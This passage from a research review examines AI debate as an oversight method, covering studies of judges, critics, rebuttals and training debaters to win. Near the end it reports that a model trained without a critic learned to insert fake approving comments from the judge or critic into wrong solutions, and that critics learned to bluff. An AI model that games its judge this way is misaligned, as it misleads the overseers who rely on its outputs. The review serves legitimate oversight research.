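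Batra and colleagues measured this loss of independence in real models. If the correctness of three agents has a correlation of ρ, their vote corrects errors about as well as a vote among

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent agents. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, this number was between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate. It was between 1.70 and 2.10 when the agents had reconsidered alone.

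The mathematical argument depends on its update rule, in which an agent counts answers and ignores the reasons for them, so a flawless proof and a lucky guess each add 1 to an answer's count. Because the theorem assumes that agents respond only to these counts, it can't be evidence that real agents do. In the experiments, average accuracy mostly stayed about level over five rounds, as the theorem predicts, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%.

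Choi and colleagues also tried to break the balance. When they stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This method isn't usable in practice because it requires knowing which answers are right. Versions that instead favoured the majority's answer averaged about 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than the vote.

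Later papers add some of what the model leaves out. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), agents also criticise what they read, and debate training can improve expected accuracy if it makes this criticism favour the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets an upward drift when agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the theorem with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under other assumptions. In the experiments in *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gained little over a vote, as the theorem predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept an advantage across rounds. Two small models don't establish a trend, but the result for Qwen2.5-7B may not apply to stronger debaters.

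### Whether models respond to reasons or only to answers

Batra and colleagues tested directly whether agents do more than count. They gave an agent four versions of its peers' messages: complete, with only the answer, with only the reasoning, and with nothing. They then measured how strongly the agent leaned towards the peer's answer Y over its own previous answer X:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

With Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone raised m by 0.59, which multiplied the odds of Y over X by 1.8. The reasoning alone raised m by 1.31, which multiplied the odds by 3.7. The reasoning accounted for 69% of the two effects combined, and for 60% with Gemma-4-E4B. These shares may be too high, because the researchers removed only the line with the final answer, and an argument usually reveals its conclusion. Even so, the reasoning clearly had an effect of its own, contrary to the counting model.

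The researchers could also remove a message inside the network by stopping later parts of the model from attending to it. This isolates the message's effect less precisely than deleting the text does. In Llama and Gemma, blocking attention removed more than the whole effect of the message (132% and 117%), so it must have disturbed something else. In Qwen it removed only 80%, because some of that model's layers pass information along by a route that the block doesn't affect.

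Reasoning may still have an effect because of its appearance rather than its content. Hao and colleagues had one peer recommend a wrong answer and varied only what accompanied the recommendation. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
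| With generic text that never addresses the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The generic text made statements such as that the option fits the overall direction of the question. Compared with a bare claim, it made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer, so text that merely looked like an argument was enough to have an effect. It made DeepSeek less likely to do so. All three models followed specific wrong reasoning more often than generic text, although the specific reasoning was about 100 tokens longer.

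The rates are not typical, because Hao and colleagues chose the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, and in about half of them the "previous answer" in the prompt was not the one the model had given. The comparison between rows is more reliable, and it shows a risk for oversight, since a debater that responds to the substance of an argument can be misled by a well-made false one.

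### Real arguments against filler

Persuasion is hard to distinguish from correction when multiple-choice questions have right answers. Qian avoided this problem by using opinion questions, and measured the same debates at five levels to see how far disagreement reached.

| Layer | What Qian measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| A: stated agreement | The label each member gave its own reply, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | With no instruction about tone, members strongly agreed in 65–92% of replies |
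| B: the reply's text | A separate model's rating of the text, made without seeing the label | It matched the label in 82–92% of replies |
| C: position after each turn | Whether the member changed its answer | It did so in 4–5% of turns |
| D: strength of position | The probability of the member's answer, and its rating of its own earlier statement | The answer's probability barely moved, but one model's rating fell |
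| E: whole debate | Whether the member's last answer was the same as its first | It was the same in 92–97% of comparisons |

Qian assigned friendly, neutral or hostile instructions to turns in advance, regardless of what the members had said, which made tone a controlled test. Hostile instructions sharply reduced strong agreement, but what replaced it depended on the models. In pairs of GPT-5.6 Terra, 71% of replies under hostile instructions were qualified agreement and only 12% were qualified disagreement. In pairs of models from different developers, 44% were qualified disagreement. Strong disagreement appeared in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

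Members rarely changed their answers, and when they did, it was mainly after conceding. When a member reported strong agreement after the other had pushed back, it changed its answer every time in committees of GPT models and 55% of the time in mixed committees. Members that kept disagreeing changed their answers at most 3% of the time. An explicit concession is therefore much better evidence of a changed position than continued disagreement, although these figures are based on only 16 to 20 concessions for each type of committee.

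Layer D includes the counterfactual test. Qian gave a member two prompts that were identical except for the incoming message, which was the peer's real argument in one and a neutral sentence about procedure, repeated to roughly the same length, in the other. The member then rated its agreement with its own earlier statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

When both members had been disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. When the peer had strongly agreed, the ratings were almost equal, at 6.84 and 6.86. So the model was reacting to the content of the message, not just to receiving one. Inkling's rating again fell only slightly, from 6.97 to 6.84.

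The probability that Qwen would choose its existing answer fell only from 91.2% to 90.9% in these disagreements. Having already stated an answer mattered far more. Before Qwen's first reply in a debate, the answer it had chosen had an average probability of 45.9% if the prompt contained only the question, and 93.0% if the prompt also contained the discussion so far, including Qwen's initial answer. Jang and colleagues' agents also reached much the same positions in monologues as in discussions. A model's own words may often influence it more than the other side's do.

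Qian's members all had the same information, so they had little to learn from each other. Qian expects models with different information or tools to change their positions more. The filler test also can't show whether the particular objection mattered, since any disagreement might have lowered the rating as much. Testing that requires replacing one objection with another.

### Swapping the opponent's speech

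Researchers need a different outcome measure for debaters with assigned sides, because these debaters can't change their answers. Carro and colleagues, for example, told their debaters, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." A researcher can still swap the opponent's speech and measure whether the content of the reply changes.

No published study appears to run this test on debaters with assigned sides. Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced peers' messages in collaborative debate, but they looked at the agents' answers, not at what the agents wrote. Qian's experiment with forced opposition is closer, since it recorded whether listeners' replies became more critical. But the listeners could choose their own positions, and Qian did not check which argument they answered. Elasky and colleagues removed rebuttals only from the transcript the judge read, which tests the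 judge and not the debaters.

The test would be simple to run on the dispute over the letter dated 1862:

1. Stop the debate just before debater A's second speech.
2. From that point, use two versions of B's speech with similar length and strength. One objects that the town took the name Milbrook only in 1871, and the other that the ink was not yet on sale in 1862.
3. Have A reply 20 times to each version.
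4. Delete the sentences in A's replies that merely name or repeat the objection, then list the claims that remain.
5. Compare how often each claim appears after each version.

The results might look like this.

| Claim in A's reply | After the objection about the town | After the objection about the ink |
|---|---|---|
| The paper is right for the 1860s | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| An 1859 newspaper calls the town Milbrook | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
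| A shop was selling this ink in 1860 | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

A would clearly be adapting its evidence to the objection. If A only praised each objection and then repeated its opening, the two columns would be nearly the same once the praise was removed. Another way to score the test is to show a reader one of the shortened replies with both objections and ask which objection A had read. Readers would be right about half the time if the replies didn't depend on the objection.

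Everything else about B's speech should stay the same, including its label and its place in the prompt. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's message as the agent's own, the odds that the agent would give that message's answer rose by a factor of two to four. Moving the message elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. Including a paraphrase of the original objection would also help. If A's evidence changes as much after a paraphrase as after a new objection, A is responding to the wording.

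A debater could fail this test because it answers both objections whichever one it receives. A may mention the newspaper and the shop in all 40 replies, for example, and then swapping the speeches will make no difference. A low score should therefore prompt a second check of whether the replies answer the objection, and A replies badly only if it fails both checks.

A debater could also pass the test for a bad reason, because citing an invented newspaper would change the content of its reply as much as citing a real one. A stricter version would use arguments with known errors. In the 20-step argument about the bridge, only step 13 is false. The researcher could have the critic attack step 13 in one version and a sound step in the other, with equal confidence and detail. A debater that follows the argument should correct or withdraw step 13 and defend the sound step. One that defends both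 steps in the same way is responding to being attacked, and one that concedes both is responding to the critic's confidence.

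## Whether judges make use of the exchange

A debater can answer its opponent's argument completely and still not affect the verdict, because the judge may ignore the answer. The direct test is to give a judge the same debate with and without the replies and compare the verdicts. Few researchers have done this. Most compare debate with consultancy, which has no opponent. If verdicts are better in debate, the replies may have helped the judge, or hearing a second side may have been enough.

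### Evidence the judge cannot see

In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, the questions were about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters argued in their own words and could show the judge short quotations. Debates were about two thirds as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text, so having an opponent seems to have helped the judge see the relevant passages sooner.

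Judges decided when to stop. Their score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is their final probability for the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. If a judge gave the right answer a probability of 80%, another round would improve their score only if it raised that probability above about 83%. In 33% of wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped too early, and more replies might have prevented some of these mistakes. But in 46% of wrong verdicts, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and another round would not necessarily have fixed that. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

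The gains also depended on hiding the passage from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that debates between language models helped judges who had not read the passage, but Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage weakens when the judge can read it. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found little benefit over letting the judge answer directly. Carro and colleagues report that in the earliest tests, by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions of this kind, whether the debaters had one turn or two. Much of the benefit in the later experiments may have come from the quotations rather than the argument about them.

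### Five pairs of models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported experiments in which the judge could see everything. They used 976 competitive programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is right, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A strong model wrote a solution. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. The solver and critic then exchanged two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was right.

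The table gives the judge's accuracy, calculated from the published error rates. The last column is the accuracy of the critic's own decision to agree or disagree.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
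| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 78.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 11 percentage points for the first three pairs and by about 1 point for the other two. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, but after a debate it judged more than 90% of the solutions correctly.

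Nearly all of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted about 61% of wrong solutions after a consultancy and 33% after a debate. The share fell from 49% to 22% with Gemini and from 70% to 47% with Claude, but stayed at 42% with gpt-oss. A developer who trains a model on such verdicts rewards it for every wrong solution the judge accepts.

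Elasky and colleagues reported their main results in macro-F1, which some readers may distrust. For a single class, such as solutions the judge calls right,

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m),

where h is the number of solutions the judge correctly puts in the class, f the number it wrongly puts there, and m the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "right" and the F1 for "wrong". The measure has a good purpose. About 74% of the larger Qwen model's solutions were right, so a judge who accepted everything would be 74% accurate but score only 0.42 on macro-F1.

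The drawback is that macro-F1 also changes when a judge merely accepts fewer solutions. If half the solutions are right, a judge who tosses a coin scores 0.50 and one who accepts 90% of solutions at random scores about 0.40, although neither can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Judges accepted more solutions after consultancies than after debates, which favours debate on this measure. But if judges had accepted solutions at random, at the rates recorded for the three successful pairs, their scores would have differed by only 1 to 2 points between the formats. The reported gains were 14.0 to 15.7 points, and accuracy also rose, so the gains are real.

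The size of the gains is less certain. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its solution and to construct its own check. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pair, debate's macro-F1 gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. They treat the lower figure as more reliable. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because it gave more verdicts in a form the program could not read.

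### Checking a criticism or summarising it

Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than a judge who saw only the solution. In the smaller Qwen pair it was 1.5 points more accurate, and in the gpt-oss pair 3.5 points less accurate.

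It was not enough for the debater to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, which was true of all five pairs.

There are only five pairs, and the three that gained were also the most capable, so something else about stronger models could explain the pattern. An experiment with a different judge gives stronger evidence that a critic adds little when the judge could have found the mistake anyway. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's existing transcripts to a judge as large as the debaters, macro-F1 for consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while macro-F1 for debate stayed at about 0.84. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt as well, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

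To find out what judges did with the criticism, the researchers had Claude Opus read the judges' written verdicts and fill out a questionnaire on each one, with questions such as whether the judge had worked through the solution independently, relied on the debaters' claims, or built an explanation for accepting a wrong answer. Claude reviewed every verdict on the puzzles. For the code problems, it reviewed a sample from the larger Qwen pair, with about 20 cases for each of four outcomes (right solutions accepted or rejected, and wrong solutions accepted or rejected), along with the other two pairs' verdicts on the same problems.

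The table shows how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the solution for themselves.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen pair | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini pair | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude pair | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss pair | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Smaller Qwen pair | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

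Two transcripts from one programming problem show the difference. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure of linked nodes, whose branch sizes added up to a given total. With three nodes the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3. Without a critic, the larger Qwen pair's judge went through the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. When a critic explained the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried a case that neither debater had mentioned, and found the error.

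In one problem judged by gpt-oss-20B, the program printed 4 for the input 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic named this input in its last speech but misstated the program's output. The judge then wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not have. The judge also argued against a different point that the critic had made in an earlier speech, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

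The gpt-oss verdict shows why the review is hard to do from text alone. Its table of checks looks like verification, and a reviewer has to compare it with the program to see that the judge made it up. Nobody compared Claude's labels with a person's. The researchers also added categories during the review without relabelling earlier transcripts. Claude may have been lenient with the verdicts of another Claude model. Each percentage for the code problems has a margin of roughly 10 to 13 points. These problems could not easily explain a fall from 82% to 16%, so the gpt-oss judge almost certainly checked less when a critic was present.

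The evidence that the successful judges used the criticism well is weaker. The table covers only correct verdicts. The review found that in 89% to 100% of the cases where judges accepted a wrong puzzle solution, they had tested it against the proposer's own rule and never questioned the rule. With a critic present, the judges were also about as accurate as the critic, as they would be if they simply copied its verdict. To distinguish copying from checking, one would have to measure how often the judge noticed when the critic was wrong.

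### Removing the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues tested whether the exchange affected verdicts by comparing full debates with versions in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening. The next table shows how many verdicts differed when the judge also read the later speeches.

| Debater and judge | Debates | Accepted, then rejected | Rejected, then accepted | Change in error rate |
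|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen pair | 976 | 14 | 22 | +0.8 points |
| Gemini pair | 120 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 points |
| Claude pair | 119 | 4 | 3 | −0.8 points |
| gpt-oss pair | 982 | 39 | 24 | −1.1 points |
| Smaller Qwen pair | 988 | 28 | 104 | −0.2 points |

Rebuttals did not measurably change the quality of the verdicts. For the larger Qwen pair, a debate without rebuttals cost about a third as much. If the aim is to label solutions as right or wrong, Elasky and colleagues suggest asking for one independent criticism and nothing more.

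The smaller Qwen judge did react to the rebuttals. It changed 132 verdicts, mostly towards accepting the solution, and checked for itself in 53% of the reviewed cases instead of 25%. The changes were wrong about as often as right, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that this judge ignored the rebuttals.

This seriously challenges the idea that debate works because the two sides answer each other, but the experiment removed only part of the engagement. The proposer's defence and the critic's answer to it seem to have added nothing, but the critic's opening is already a reply, since the critic has read the solution and says what is wrong with it. Adding text from a speaker who had not examined the solution did not help. When the researchers added a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution, macro-F1 did not change significantly with the larger Qwen pair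 and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller one.

Adding up the critics' decisions shows that they agreed with the solution in 68% to 82% of debates, depending on the pair, so most rebuttals also had little to answer. In the larger Qwen pair, the critic disagreed about 220 times. Even if all 36 changed verdicts came from those disputes, the rebuttals changed the verdict in only 16% of them. An analysis limited to disputed solutions would be a fairer test of whether rebuttals matter.

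Some of the rebuttals were also poor. In one puzzle, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and called it an illegal colour. The proposer quoted the row correctly, and the critic repeated the accusation. In a programming problem, the critic skipped a line when tracing the code and so got the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic gave the same trace again. If a critic does not take in the answer to its objection, its second speech gives the judge nothing new. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the judges ignored useful rebuttals or the rebuttals contained little of use.

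A broader objection is that a critic that chooses its own side is not an adversary. The prompts described the debate as a collaborative review in which both participants could win, so a sceptic could call it a grader working with an assistant. Elasky and colleagues chose this format because it allows a fair comparison with open consultancy and suits the task of labelling solutions. But oversight also has to work when a debater is trying to mislead the judge. A critic rewarded for every successful attack will sometimes attack sound solutions, and the proposer then needs a chance to answer. Elasky and colleagues did not test that case, and they say their results do not show how useful rebuttals are in training.

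### Ten coding questions

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, used critics that tried to make the solution lose, and found that rebuttals sometimes helped. The experiment imitated training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, more than 50,000 texts in all. After each possible exchange, a weaker judge estimated the probability that the proposer was right.

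The group used these estimates to select solutions by a method called best-of-n, which draws n solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If N solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N, the chance of selecting the one with rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n therefore favours the solutions the judge prefers, much as training does. The selected solutions become more accurate if the judge can tell good solutions from bad, but if it can be fooled, they become less accurate while winning more often. The critic can select critiques in the same way, keeping the one that most lowers the proposer's score.

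On ten programming questions from LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. On proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, rebuttals lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, so they seem to have led the judge to accept wrong proofs.

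Longer transcripts did not explain the gains on code and puzzles. Giving the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the debate used still produced worse results than debate. On the Lean proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate did.

Ten questions are a very small sample. Generating thousands of texts makes the result for each question more precise, but doesn't show whether it holds for other questions. If the effect of rebuttals typically varied by 20 percentage points from one question to another, the average over ten would have a margin of about 14 points either way. The group had also picked questions that Sonnet solved less than 60% of the time. A second set of 30 randomly chosen questions from the three tasks showed broadly the same pattern, which makes a fluke less likely. The group says it cannot draw broad conclusions. The experiment is reasonable evidence that rebuttals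 can help, but it doesn't establish how often or by how much.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Elasky and colleagues measured whether the verdict on a given solution was right, while Arcadia Alignment measured whether the solutions the judge preferred were right, after giving the proposer many chances to find something the judge would like. Arcadia Alignment's judges also had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first, so a rebuttal may have done some of the checking for them. The debaters had no room to reason either. Critics often named several false flaws before they reached a real one, and a rebuttal is useful for ruling out the false ones.

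From my reading of the two studies, rebuttals probably matter most when criticism is unreliable and the judge cannot check it, but I would not call this a rule. One could test this by having a judge assess the same transcripts with and without room to reason, and comparing how much the rebuttals help in each case.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

Judges may also make poor use of a debate because they have already made up their minds. In an October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues asked people which of two statements about a scientific development was true, then showed them a debate and asked again. The topics included supersonic aircraft and the printing of human organs. Each of the 92 people in the main test read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

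Accuracy in debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6% because about 21% of judges moved from the wrong statement to the right one, while 4% moved the other way. It rose most among people who had started with a false belief about the general topic, from 20% to 44%. Consultancy changed more minds but did not improve accuracy, as 20% of judges moved to the right statement and 22.5% moved away from it. Judges' average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 in consultancy, compared with 58 to 68 in debate.

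These figures are good evidence that debate moved people in the right direction, but the judges were still not very accurate. Their final accuracy was 57.6%, and with 92 people the margin of error is about 10 points, so they may have done no better than guessing. Final accuracy after consultancy was 8.8 points lower, at 48.8%, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, so the two formats may not differ in final accuracy. The people who read debates also started out less accurate, which left them more room to improve.

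AI judges gained little in most settings. Without any instruction about what to believe, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each fell slightly, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably already knew many of the facts, and the smallest ones may have been too weak to assess the arguments.

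Debate could strengthen the belief an AI judge was told to start from, whether that belief was true or false. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started from a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started from a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy when starting from a false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Judges were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some may have been playing a role rather than weighing the arguments.

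In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued both sides with access to reference sources, and judges could ask questions.

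| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both the mainstream group and the sceptics. It had a clear advantage over consultancy for the mainstream group, but its 4.7-point advantage for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2, although a figure caption in the paper gives p < 0.01).

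Much of debate's advantage came from protecting judges who were already right. Judges who started with the true answer kept it only 49% of the time when a consultant argued for a false one. In the mainstream group, judges moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. An opponent can prevent this kind of mistake by presenting contrary evidence, without answering anything the other debater has said.

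Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the persuasion strategies in each session. Both models found conflicting evidence in 67% of debates, but arguments about inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% to 8%. Debaters appear to have presented evidence against the claim far more often than they attacked each other's reasoning. The labels don't show which strategy changed a judge's mind.

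AI judges did better here than in the study by Carro and colleagues. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, about the same as people. Its accuracy was 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and the debaters also knew these details. The debaters' sources may have given the judges facts they lacked, which would fit the explanation that debate helps most by supplying missing information.

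Neither study removed the replies. Carro and colleagues could easily do so, because their debaters wrote the first round without seeing each other's speeches. If judges were as accurate after the first round as after all three, the improvement would have come from the two opening cases.

### Persuasive arguments and good ones

An argument can look like good engagement and still not persuade the judge. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, all four models persuaded the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, more often when they argued for the side they favoured, although GPT-5 tended to rate their arguments for the other side more highly.

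Carro and colleagues take the difference in persuasiveness as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler possibility is that the judge's opinions were similar to the debaters', in which case a debater would win more often on its favoured side however well it argued. The judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different models, sides and speaking orders. On average, about 85% of them favoured the same side, compared with about 58% if it had tossed a coin. The judge may have had its own opinion on most questions, or one side may have been easier to defend.

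The ratings are no better a guide to what the judge used. GPT-5 compared arguments for opposite sides of a question, so the side an argument took could also have affected its ratings. In this experiment, a developer who rewarded debaters for the qualities GPT-5 rated highly would have favoured the arguments that lost more often.

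## How training to win changes the way debaters reply

Most experiments so far used debaters that did not learn from the verdicts. Debaters trained to win may learn to find real errors or to write things that a weak judge mistakes for real errors.

### From a verdict to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a debater tries several replies to the same prompt, and training makes the replies that win more of the judge's votes more likely. In a simple setup, the proposer's reward is r, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If the judge votes eight times and sides with the proposer six times, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

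Suppose the critic of the 20-step bridge argument tries two replies. The first explains that step 13 uses the strength of the wrong grade of steel, and the judge votes against the argument six times out of eight. The second calls the argument fatally unsound without naming a step, and the judge votes against it seven times out of eight. Training then favours the second reply, because the reward depends only on the judge's votes. If the judge checked the steps, the first reply would win more votes and training would favour it.

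### Debaters that learned to quote more

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters in 2024. The only earlier attempt in oversight research, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, had not made judges more accurate. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model, and questions about short stories that the judge could not read. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

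The trained debater beat the version it started from in 82.5% of debates, and judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with trained debaters. Its speeches quoted 96% more words from the story. A consultant trained in the same way did not make judges more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first.

The training seems to have improved the debaters' evidence more than their replies. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. In a sample debate about why a fictional family is travelling, each debater says in their second speech that the other's argument is "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. The two sentences are nearly identical apart from the name, but both would count as replies because each refers to specific evidence from the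 other side.

### Training against a weaker judge

Google DeepMind's Gemini experiment, published in August 2026, tested whether debate could stop a model from learning to fool its judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems like those in the American AIME competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

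One model learned to be both proposer and critic, and could reason privately before each turn. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and these votes set the rewards described above. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run, where they rewarded the proposer directly for being right.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

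MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of right solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of them along with 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is 85% accurate, with a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.63. If the proposer then learns to fool the judge into accepting 27 wrong solutions along with all 70 right ones, accuracy falls only to 73%, but MCC falls to 0.27. Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC during training as the sign of judge hacking.

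The MCC fell steadily when the proposer trained without a critic, but remained stable for much longer when it trained with one. The table shows the proposer's highest accuracy on problems it had not trained on.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The 45% is rough, because the gain is only 2.1 percentage points and the last row comes from a single run. The researchers also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates their certainty.

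They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. Without one, accuracy rose and then fell, and a developer who lacked the true answers would not know when to stop training. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems.

The proposer trained without a critic learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob, the critic's name in the prompts. About 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. In a wrong solution to a puzzle about a secretary's pile of letters, it wrote, "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." No critic had read the solution, but the judge accepted it. An LLM scoring replies for engagement might also rate this text highly, because it appears to consider an opponent's view.

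### What the critics learned to say

With the standard judge, critics mainly pointed out skipped or unjustified steps in the proposer's solution, which often convinced the judge, or quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real. Quibbles won some of the eight votes but rarely most of them.

Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later. The usual prompt was to confirm correct solutions, but critics given this prompt learned the same combative behaviour as those prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution. The reward overrode the instruction because confirming a correct solution helps the critic's opponent win.

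Two sample critiques show how similar a good objection and a bluff can look. In one problem, the proposer found a lower limit for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic explained that, at that limit, an equation that needed three positive roots would have only one real root. The objection was correct, and the judge ruled against the solution. In another problem, the critic claimed that a correct solution treated zero inconsistently. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim. Both critiques said they had found the "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from the prompt, and they differed only in whether their mathematics was right.

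The critics may have bluffed because this judge made honest criticism hard to learn. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly. Its main difficulty was therefore probably getting the judge to agree. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too random to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its first opinion too rarely.

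It is also unclear how much the critic has to learn. In preliminary runs, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that the critic must train alongside the proposer. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment found that using best-of-n selection to choose the critic's most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. It could not rule out a small effect, and suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to beat a fixed one. Selecting from existing critiques also can't produce the new habits a model may develop over a long training run.

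### Invented quotations and the rebuttal turn

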